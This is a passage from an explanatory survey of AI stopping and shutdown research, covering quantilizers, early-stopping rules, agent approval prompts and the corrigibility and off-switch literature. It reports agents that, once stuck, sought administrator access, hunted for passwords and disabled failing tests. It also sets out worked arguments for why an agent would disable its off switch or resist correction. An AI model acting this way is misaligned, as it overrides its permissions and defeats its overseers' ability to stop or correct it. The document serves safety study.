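$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

With *q* = 0.1, no plan is more than ten times as likely as before. Plans below the cut are never chosen, and their probability is redistributed among the plans above it.

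This also limits harm that the score ignores. If *c*(*a*) is the hidden harm done by plan *a*, and is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most ten times that of an ordinary plan, even though nobody has said what the harm is. This limit helps with stopping because most people who fill a cauldron stop at the brim without being told, so most ordinary plans include a stop that isn't part of the score. If one ordinary plan in 1,000 keeps pouring past the brim, the quantilizer chooses such a plan at most one time in 100, while a maximiser chooses one every time if overfilling scores highest.

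Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee if the developer knows that ordinary plans do little hidden harm on average, and if any error in the score overstates a plan's true value. Carey shows that if the score can instead be wrong without limit in both directions, the quantilizer has no guarantee and only straightforward imitation of people has one.

The bound applies to good plans as well as disastrous ones. If one person in a million would think of a particular cure for a disease, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 finds it at most one time in 100,000. Lowering *q* makes the agent more capable but weakens the protection proportionally. For the bound to hold, the agent must also choose a whole plan at once. If it instead makes a fresh draw from the top 10% at every step, a given sequence of two steps can become 100 times as likely as before, and a sequence of six steps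 a million times as likely.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty scores. A program trained only to maximise its score exploited the faulty score in all three. In a pinball game, it trapped the ball between two bumpers and left it bouncing there indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than this program by the true measure on every task. Compared with a program that just imitated the human players, one quantilizer did clearly better on a task with a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of recorded games, so they only approximated the quantilizer of the theory.

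### Stopping the optimisation early

A developer can also limit optimisation by ending training sooner. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to do this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a worse guide once people start aiming at it. In training, a proxy reward and the true reward may rise together for a while before the true reward starts to fall. The aim is to stop before it falls, without knowing the true reward.

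The developer does have to know roughly how wrong the proxy could be. Karwowski and colleagues remove the parts of each reward function that can't affect which behaviour is better, then treat what remains as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every combination of situation and action. They measure error by the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all behaviour identically. The developer must supply an upper limit, *θ*, on this angle.

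They describe the system's behaviour by a list, *η*, of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. If *J* is the expected total of the proxy reward *R*, training should stop at the first step *i* where

$$\frac{J_{i+1}-J_i}{\lVert \eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R\rVert$$

The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour. At first, training can move straight in the proxy's direction, and the gain is at its maximum. Later, limits on what behaviour is possible force training to turn away by an angle *φ*, and the gain falls to ‖*R*‖ cos *φ*. The true reward could point up to *θ* further from the direction of training. If *φ* and *θ* add up to more than 90 degrees, which is equivalent to cos *φ* being less than sin *θ*, the next step might lower the true reward. For a *θ* of 30 degrees, training should stop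 when the gain falls below half its maximum. For 10 degrees, it can continue until the gain is about 17% of the maximum.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world and its size. The loss is large because the rule stops training when continuing would lower the true reward in one possible case, even though it would raise it in most others.

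Estimating *θ* is the weak point. Karwowski and colleagues suggest basing it on the amount of training data, or on a slow but reliable check such as expert judgement. If the estimate is too high, training just stops sooner than necessary, but an estimate that is too low can lead to a result as bad as having no stopping rule. The rule also applies only to training, so the finished system could still continue a task long after it should have stopped, if it had learned to do so by the time training ended.

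### Handing control back to the user

Commercial agents also stop to ask for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires approval for each action by default. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry lists running commands, editing files and reading files outside the starting folder as actions that need permission. Unlike a step limit, an approval request gives a person who is paying attention the chance to notice that a task has become a bad idea.

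Many users turn the approvals off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. They seem to be moving from checking every action to watching and interrupting when needed. This kind of oversight works less well when an agent acts faster than its user can follow.

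Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and it also stops to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval for an action (11%). Users interrupt 17% of the time because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Anthropic warns that these figures don't measure whether Claude stops at the right moments.

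*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, tests this more directly. It takes programming and database tasks that models could usually solve and removes or muddles several pieces of information in each. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions, and it can't reliably solve the task by guessing. To discourage agents from asking about everything, the score combines the share of gaps an agent finds with the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that finds four of five gaps but asks fifty questions scores only 14.5%.

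In an April 2026 paper by Trinh and colleagues, models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks when they had all the information, and 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. Training a smaller model to ask better questions improved its results, including on a kind of task it hadn't trained on. Newer models are much better. In early December, Meta's Muse Wonder had the top score, 79.67, on Scale Labs' leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the April paper, had 38.33 on the same leaderboard.

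In *HiL-Bench* the agent can finish the job once it has asked. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when they can't finish without outside help. They introduced faults into 102 software repair tasks, such as making the source files read-only. They gave eight models 80 steps per task and let the models end a run by reporting that they couldn't check their work. For each run, the researchers identified the step at which the agent had seen enough to know it was stuck.

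For faults that needed outside help, agents took an average of seven or eight steps to gather enough evidence to stop. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and 34.0% of the runs used up the budget. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had found by the fifth step that it had no permission to edit the files, but it went on to try to gain administrator access, look for protected passwords and disable the failing test. Every unsafe request the researchers detected in these runs came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. Two versions of GPT-5.6 never ran out of steps, but Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 often did.

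Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions to use it for faults they couldn't fix. The share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share that included unsafe requests after the evidence was available fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. This suggests that much of the persistence came from agents treating completion as the only acceptable result. The finding is encouraging because adding a tool is far easier than retraining a model. However, the faults in this test made the task impossible, and an agent that learns to hand over such tasks may still finish one that is feasible but has become harmful.

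The tool also led some agents to give up too soon. When the fault was temporary and would have cleared after two failed attempts, ten runs ended in a request for help with no repair made. Nine of those were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. The smallest model, by contrast, asked for help in only about a fifth of the runs that needed it. Chen and colleagues gave that model a monitor that detects signs of a persistent fault and prompts the agent to review what it can still do. In a separate test where asking for help got the fault fixed, the monitor raised the share of successful repairs from 7.6% to 21.8%.

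## Why an agent may act against its off switch

When an agent's stop conditions fail, people have to stop it from outside. The strong version of the argument holds that a capable agent may resist being turned off because it couldn't then finish its work. This idea is older than language models, and its simplest form can be explained with arithmetic alone.

### The broom's reason to disable the switch

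Money, information and staying in operation help with almost any goal, so an agent may pursue them even if it values none of them for its own sake. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. A goal is *instrumental* if an agent pursues it only because it helps with another goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental ones. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls self-preservation perhaps the most obvious example of a shared instrumental goal.

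The argument doesn't require a survival instinct. Give Mickey's broom an off switch, and go back to its original score of 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise. The broom expects to fill the cauldron with probability 0.99 if nobody interferes, but it sees a 10% chance that Mickey will switch it off before it has carried any water. It could disable the switch first, at a cost of 0.01 in lost time. Its two options score

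$$\text{leave the switch alone: } 0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.891$$

$$\text{disable the switch: } 0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$$

The broom disables the switch for the same reason it would unlock a door on the way to the well. Given what the broom gives up to do this, disabling the switch is worthwhile whenever the chance of being switched off is above about 1%.

Whether the broom disables its off switch depends on how much work is left. Suppose the broom has carried its forty buckets, the cauldron is full with probability 0.99, and one more bucket would raise this to 0.999. Being switched off now would lower the broom's expected utility by only 0.009. Disabling the switch would lower it by 0.01, so the broom leaves the switch alone even if it is certain that Mickey is about to use it. If disabling the switch carried no penalty, the broom would disable it to avoid even that small loss.

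Almost any other task could replace the cauldron in this calculation, which is why Bostrom expected the pattern to be common. But the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Bostrom's statement of the thesis combines two claims. The first is that certain things would help agents with a wide range of goals, and the second is that agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. The broom has no such values, so it would pursue whatever helps it fill the cauldron.

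### Counting the goals that favour being off

The informal argument relies on the phrase "most goals", which *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) made precise. Turner and colleagues model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that move an agent between them. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects that number at every step it spends there. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. They hold the world fixed, vary the reward function, and ask which actions are usually optimal.

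Suppose an agent can either switch off or carry on and settle permanently in one of three rooms. Each of these four endings gives a fixed reward forever. If the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them to the endings. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will choose the ending worth 3. That ending is the off state in six of the 24 assignments, so the agent carries on in the other three-quarters.

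Each assignment is a *permutation* of the others, with the same numbers in a different order. Turner and colleagues consider all the ways to shuffle the rewards of any reward function among the states. They prove that if the agent could settle somewhere other than the off state, at least as many of these permutations favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up off. The three-in-four figure comes from having three rooms, and the general theorem doesn't guarantee it.

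They also define *power* as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

*V*\* is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from state *s*, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front turns the total into a per-step figure. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the off state has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. The state from which the agent can choose among three rooms has power 3/4, the average of the best of three draws, so by this measure staying on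 is a way of seeking power.

Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, most reward functions favour going right, including ones unrelated to the game's score. They conclude that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

These results apply to optimal behaviour in a finite model. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect the main conclusions to hold there too. They also warn that some permutations of rewards may be more likely than others in practice. Developers don't choose among these permutations at random. Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward, and *The Veto Variable* applies this caution to his theorems.

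Thorstad questions whether counting permutations can predict behaviour. He replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states which the agent can never leave and in which it does something like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. The counting argument would then imply that developers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. Replying that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off means no longer relying on the number of states to predict behaviour.

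He also doubts that an agent with one set of values could easily have had a shuffled version of them. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 did not avoid the reverse values by luck. Adding blackmail and murder as options multiplies the permutations in which a crime ranks highest, but it hardly makes the person more likely to commit one. The same applies to methodically trained systems, so we can infer little from the theorem about any system whose training selected its values for a reason.

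A result about trained agents therefore has to take account of what the training rewarded.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to supply this. They assume that training gives an agent a goal, which they represent as a reward function. The goal may differ from the one the developers rewarded, but the agent's behaviour in training must be optimal for it. They call the goals that meet this condition the *training-compatible* set. In the coin game, for example, the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level".

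The agent then faces a situation it never met in training, where it can shut down or carry on into other states that are also new. Because the agent visited none of these states in training, swapping the rewards between two of them gives another goal that fits the training equally well.

Suppose the agent could carry on to a room and stay there. In this model, it collects the off state's reward once but the room's reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.8, staying in the room is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 times the reward for a single step. If the goal gives 6 for being off and 1 for each step in the room, the agent prefers shutdown, by 6 to 5. If the two rewards are swapped, being off is worth 1 and staying in the room is worth 30, so the agent carries on.

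If there are *n* states to which the agent can keep returning, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* swapped counterparts that don't. Krakovna and Kramar prove that these counterparts never coincide. The share of training-compatible goals that favour avoiding shutdown is therefore at least

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is three quarters for three such states and 99% for 99 of them.

To get from a share of goals to a probability, the paper assumes that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. It lists this as a simplifying assumption, along with a high discount factor, rewards that are never negative, and a new situation from which the agent can't reach any state it saw in training.

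The random choice is the weakest of these assumptions, as Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He imagines an agent that has learned in training not to steal goats or garden snakes, and then comes across an unattended albino snake. If every goal compatible with its training were equally likely, the agent would be at least as likely to steal the snake as to walk away. Real systems learn general concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases, though imperfectly. An agent that has learned to honour stop requests in many situations will probably honour one in a similar situation.

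The coin experiment partly supports both sides. The agent learned an unintended goal, but one that had always gone together with reward, whereas a random choice from the compatible set could have picked any of countless goals with no such connection. Shutdown behavior therefore depends on what stopping and continuing went together with in training. Thorstad accepts that present training may include too few stop requests, but he points out that the theorem doesn't show this.

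Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will still do so in a slightly different one. They consider a setting in which every nearly optimal policy shuts down within some average number of steps. They prove that in a sufficiently similar setting, policies even closer to optimal will take less than one extra step on average. The exception is an agent that "plays dead" by moving to a state that closely resembles being off but from which it can return. An arbitrarily small change to the setting can create such a state. For language models, they prove a limit on how quickly the probability of shutting down can fall as the inputs change. These results give some support for testing an agent under conditions close to those of its actual use, but they assume an agent that already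 shuts down.

### An agent that can influence its button

Thornley asks what an agent will do if it cares at all whether someone presses its shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, in which case it expects a press with, say, 10% probability. It can also try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to 2%, or try to cause one, which raises it to 90%. Its choice affects nothing else.

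Thornley assumes that the agent acts as if it has beliefs and preferences, and that these meet six conditions:

1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which other options are available.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would do after each action.
3. It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
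5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
6. If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of getting the better one.

He proves that an agent of this kind will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers to stay on, and to cause it if it prefers to be off. Because the agent doesn't care about tampering as such, its three options differ only in how they divide probability between "on" and "off". It prefers better chances, so it picks the option that makes its preferred outcome most likely. Even a very slight preference is enough, since the agent gives up nothing by tampering in this setting.

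An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but Thornley's next theorem shows why a useful agent with complete preferences usually has one. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. The forum post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* gives the example of a fact-finding agent that prefers staying on and finding five facts to staying on and finding four. If the agent were indifferent between each of these and being off, it would have to be indifferent between finding four facts and finding five, which would make it bad at its job.

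Thornley's example has short runs, which end early because someone presses the button, and long runs. A run of either length can produce zero to five facts, and the agent always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, so it prefers either the short run or the long one in at least 30.

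His remaining theorem drops the assumption that the agent loses nothing by tampering. A patient agent gives up something now for more later, as useful work often requires. Suppose the fact-finder would rather find 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first. Thornley shows that it would also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. A more patient agent will give up more to influence the button.

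These theorems apply to any agent that meets their conditions, whatever its goal, but it is less clear which trained systems do. A language model's choices can vary with the wording of a prompt or the order of the options, so its preferences may not be stable enough for the theorems to apply. In that case, the theorems would not predict whether the model would resist being switched off. Thornley uses the theorems as a list of conditions to examine. He argues that a developer can be sure an agent won't tamper with its shutdown button only if the developer is sure that the agent violates at least one condition.

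### What changes when someone asks

Thorstad's main objection to Thornley's first theorem is that it doesn't include a request for the agent to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which generally prefers eating what it finds on a walk to leaving it, but prefers to drop it once told to. Thorstad adds a step to Thornley's model in which a person can ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button.

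A request to stop is evidence that something may be wrong. Suppose the broom uses the fuller score, which subtracts 10 for a flood, and initially puts the chance of a flood at 0.1%. Carrying on is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and being off is worth 0. Then Mickey shouts "stop", and the broom raises its estimate to 20%. Carrying on is now worth 0.99 − 2 = −1.01, so being off scores higher. The same is true at any estimate above 9.9%.

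The calculation works only because the score includes floods. Even this broom would ignore a request made for a reason its score omits, such as noise, unless it was also unsure what its objective should be. Premise 2 limits this objection because a request helps only if it gives the agent information about something the agent already counts. An agent that expects a request might also block the switch beforehand, when it has no new evidence of trouble.

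Thorstad also argues that an agent may care whether it disobeys. Someone who respects other people's wishes sees a difference between carrying on and carrying on after being told to stop, even if the results are the same. Such an agent doesn't meet Thornley's condition that it not care about tampering in itself, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Thornley had considered training agents to be averse to tampering but doubted that developers could rely on this. An agent punished for blocking a button might learn not to block it, but still build a decoy button, persuade people with misleading arguments or get another agent to interfere. The aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large opportunity. Thorstad replies that developers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. He argues that an agent that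 sometimes does what people don't want is very different from one that ignores an emphatic warning of disaster.

Thornley and Thorstad are partly answering different questions. Thornley wants assurance that an agent will never tamper with its shutdown button, while Thorstad asks whether there is good reason to expect it to do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. An agent could fall well short of Thornley's standard even if there is little reason to expect it to tamper in the cases Thorstad considers.

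Thorstad makes a similar point about the informal argument. Staying on may help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respect for human preferences, so we can't predict what the agent will do until someone specifies its goals and their weights. He is right that the argument leaves this out. To support his claim that modern systems have such competing goals, he reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave moral reasons. But the models METR tested also disavowed cheating in conversation and then cheated on their tasks, so such an answer is weak evidence of what an agent will do during a task.

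### The dispute over instrumental convergence

Other philosophers have questioned instrumental convergence itself. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow examines what follows if an agent's desires are chosen at random. According to Thorstad's summary, such agents may tend to keep their options open, but this doesn't mean they tend to take power from people. Disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the leading accounts undermine its alarming conclusions. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler criticise the related claim that agents will protect their goals from change. They argue that an agent that drops a goal hasn't failed to pursue any goal it still has. This argument is more relevant to retraining an agent than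 to switching it off.

Tarsney replied to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper on power-seeking. He accepts that the case for instrumental convergence had lacked a satisfactory general proof, and he offers one that applies directly to survival. Once an agent is off, it has only one prospect, which is whatever happens without it. While it is on, it could usually get the same prospect by doing nothing. Everything available to it when off is therefore also available when on, and for any utility function *u* over final outcomes,

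$$\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}(\text{on})} u(l) \;\ge\; \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}(\text{off})} u(l)$$

where *L* is the set of prospects open to the agent in each condition. Staying on can't be worse, and it is strictly better if the agent could use the time to bring about something it prefers.

This avoids the Dreamland objection because it doesn't depend on how many states a model contains, but it does require "on but doing nothing" to be equivalent to "off". If the agent counts having ignored a stop request as part of the outcome, they are not equivalent, and the inequality can fail. Tarsney considers agents that object to seeking power for its own sake, and suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent's values has no reason to think such an aversion more likely than an attraction. That is fair under complete ignorance, but developers who train agents to accept stop requests are trying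 to make the aversion more likely.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices in a way that holds for every distribution of goals he allows. His prediction of power-seeking is strongest for an agent with a good chance of near-total control, and much weaker when seeking power is risky and requires giving up a lot. He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

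### What is left of the two versions

None of these objections applies to the weak version. A broom that never interferes with its switch will still flood the workshop if nobody turns it off. Thorstad's point about evidence even assumes an attentive operator, unlike the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, who noticed the danger six months too late. The agent can't learn of a danger from a request until somebody has noticed it and made the request.

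The strong version holds as a conditional claim. An agent has a reason to act against its off switch if it has work left to do, knows about the switch, can easily interfere with it, and treats neither the reason for the shutdown request nor the disobedience itself as a reason to stop. The broom example is set up to meet all of these conditions. The theorems make the reasoning precise, but they don't show how often trained systems meet the conditions, and the assumption that goals are chosen at random is too implausible to support an estimate.

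Thorstad's conclusion is also narrower than it may appear. He disputes that the arguments show it would be hard to design a competent agent that stops when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He doesn't expect critics to deny that, without substantial intervention, some leading systems will resist shutdown in some situations. A regulator worried about an agent that keeps making payments or deleting files after its operator tells it to stop needs only this second claim. Experiments are needed to measure how often agents resist shutdown, and the theory suggests varying how much of the task remains, how easily the agent can interfere, and whether anyone has told it why it should stop.

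## Designs for an agent that accepts being switched off

Mickey's broom disables its switch because being off scores 0 and carrying on scores 0.99. A designer could change the score for being off, make the broom less sure of its objective, or change how it compares outcomes. Researchers have worked out designs of all three kinds, mostly on paper, to try to solve the *shutdown problem*, which is to design an agent that stops when asked, does not interfere with whether it is asked, and is otherwise competent. Without the last condition the problem would be easy, because an object that does nothing, such as an ordinary broom, would meet the first two.

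### The requirements

The field's main term comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). A corrigible agent at least tolerates attempts by the people responsible for it to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures or reports the damage. Any agents it builds must also be corrigible.

For an agent with a shutdown button, they turned this into five requirements:

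1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal objective.

Penalizing the broom for tampering with the button leaves the same loopholes as penalizing it for locking doors. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They instead want an agent with no incentive to resist being switched off.

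### Compensating the broom for being off

Suppose being switched off also scores 0.99. Leaving the button alone then scores 0.99 whether or not Mickey presses it. Disabling the button scores 0.98, because the time it takes still lowers the score by 0.01. The broom therefore leaves the button alone, however likely Mickey is to press it. This approach is called *utility indifference*, and the version in *Corrigibility* builds on work by Stuart Armstrong, one of its co-authors.

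The compensation has to be about right. If being off scores 0.5 and the chance of a press is 10%, leaving the button alone scores 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941, so the broom disables the button. If being off scores 2, it scores higher than filling the cauldron, and a broom that couldn't reach its own button might flood the workshop to make Mickey press it.

The right amount also changes as the job goes on, since a better bucket raises what the broom expects to achieve. The formula therefore recalculates the compensation for each action *a* the agent might take before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button:

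$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+f(a) & \text{if somebody does}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{press};a]$$

Here *U*<sub>N</sub> is the normal objective and *U*<sub>S</sub> is one that rewards shutting down. The term *f*(*a*) replaces the score the agent expects when switched off with the score it would have expected if left on. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down once someone presses the button. Until then, it acts exactly as if it pursued the normal objective and believed that nobody would press it.

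An agent that acts on that assumption has no reason to keep the button working. If the wire is fraying and mending it would lower the chance of a full cauldron by 0.001, mending scores 0.989 and ignoring the wire scores 0.99, so the broom ignores it. For the same reason, it would build a second broom without a switch if that were slightly quicker than including one. This violates the fourth requirement, and raising the penalty in *U*<sub>S</sub> for a bad shutdown doesn't help, because *f*(*a*) cancels the penalty.

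The formula can also reward an agent for arranging its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent waiting for a coin toss that is worth 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so waiting is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, which is worth 10, so the compensation for being shut down would also rise to 10. The agent builds the arm because it can then expect 10 whichever way the coin lands. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", and it violates the third requirement.

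*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reviews such designs and describes an improvement called causal indifference, proposed by Taylor. An agent with this design considers what would happen if something outside its control set the instruction, instead of treating the absence of a press as evidence about the world. It therefore prepares for both instructions, so it would mend the wire and avoid building a broom that can't be stopped. But it still has no reason to give people the information they need to decide whether to press the button.

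### Learning without avoiding interruptions

An agent designed to be indifferent to shutdown uses a formula to calculate the value of being switched off. An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid its off switch without this calculation, because interruptions lower its rewards. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016).

Suppose a broom can fetch water from an indoor tap for a reward of 0.6, or cross the yard to a well for a reward of 1. Mickey dislikes having it outside in the rain, so he turns it back on half its trips across the yard, and it earns nothing for those. Trips across the yard now average 0.5, so the broom learns to use the tap. It has learned to stay where Mickey doesn't interrupt it, though nobody wanted to teach it that the well was worse. If he had instead steered it to something better than it would have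 chosen, it could have learned to seek interruptions.

Whether this happens depends on the learning method. SARSA and Q-learning are both standard algorithms. SARSA bases a place's value on the action the learner actually takes there next, so the yard's value is 0.5, the average of carrying on and turning back. Q-learning uses the best action available there. Carrying on to the well is worth 1, so the yard's value is 1 even though Mickey often forces the broom to turn back. The broom keeps heading for the well and letting him stop it. SARSA can produce the same behavior if a designer modifies it to use the action the learner would have chosen instead of the forced one.

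The result holds only if there are limits on how often interruptions occur. If Mickey turned the broom back every time, the broom would never learn the well's value. Carey and Everitt class the method as a variant of utility indifference, and it has a similar weakness. A learner that disregards interruptions has no incentive to preserve people's ability to interrupt it. Developers usually train language models with methods that, like SARSA, learn from what the model actually did. If a run earns a low grade because someone interrupted it, training may discourage whatever led to the interruption.

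### Treating a stop as information

An indifferent agent ignores any information a stop request might carry. By contrast, the robot in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tries to maximise what a person values but doesn't know exactly what that is, so it treats the person's use of the switch as evidence about those values. Thorstad draws on this work in arguing that a stop request changes what an agent should believe.

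The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act immediately, without consulting the person. It can switch itself off, which scores 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Say the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once scores 6 − 8 = −2. If the person always judges correctly, waiting scores 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. If the person is wrong 30% of the time, waiting scores

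$$0.6\times0.7\times10+0.4\times0.3\times(-20)=4.2-2.4=1.8$$

Waiting is still the best option when the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, as the second row of this table shows.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for someone wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 6.35 |

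The confident robot still defers to a perfect judge, but it acts without consulting a fallible one. With these numbers, a robot with a fallible judge acts without asking when it is more than about 82% sure and switches itself off when it is less than about 46% sure.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive to wait by

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}$$

where *U* is the action's value to the person and *π*(*U*) is the probability that the person allows it. They prove that Δ is never negative if the person is perfectly rational, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for free information, which can't make a rational decision-maker's expected result worse.

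Their model assumes less human error than a flat 30% rate, because the person is less likely to be wrong when more is at stake. Under their formula, someone who wrongly stops the +10 action 30% of the time would let the −20 action through only about 16% of the time. Waiting then scores about 3.0 for the unsure robot and 6.5 for the confident one, which still acts without waiting.

A machine is sometimes right to bypass a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. But the car and the overconfident robot follow the same rule, so an engineer can't tell from the rule which one is acting sensibly. A designer also can't solve the problem simply by making a robot very unsure. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and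 adding uncertainty to make it defer reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

### Where deference breaks down

A robot can also be wrong about what people could want. Carey showed in 2018 that an inaccurate starting belief can make such an agent ignore instructions. Carey and Everitt say this prevents people from correcting important errors. Suppose a designer gives the broom a list of objectives that Mickey might have, none of which takes flooding into account. The broom is certain that pouring scores 10, so it treats Mickey's "stop" as a mistake. If Mickey is wrong 30% of the time, waiting for him scores only 7 on average, so the broom pours without asking.

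Soares and colleagues had raised a similar objection. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure what satisfies them. It would then study whether opiates or stimulants worked better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by turning it off. It would not doubt the goal of maximising satisfaction, which is the part its programmers got wrong. Premise 2 still applies, because the specification gap has moved from the objective to the list of possible objectives.

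The game also makes the person's choice the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, find out what the person wants, and then decide for itself.

Sven Neth gives two more reasons for doubt in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). The agent might not value learning, since free information is sure to be worth having only for agents that reason in certain ways. Even an agent that does value learning might not be certain that the person's response will reveal their actual preferences.

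In the original game, the person knows at least as much about the action as the robot does. Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption in a partially observable version of the game and found that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational person. In an invented example, an agent proposes to delete some old files. It can see whether a backup exists, and only the user knows whether anyone still wants the files. The four combinations are equally likely.

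| Value of deleting | Files unwanted | Files wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Backup exists | +5 | +1 |
| No backup | +5 | −10 |

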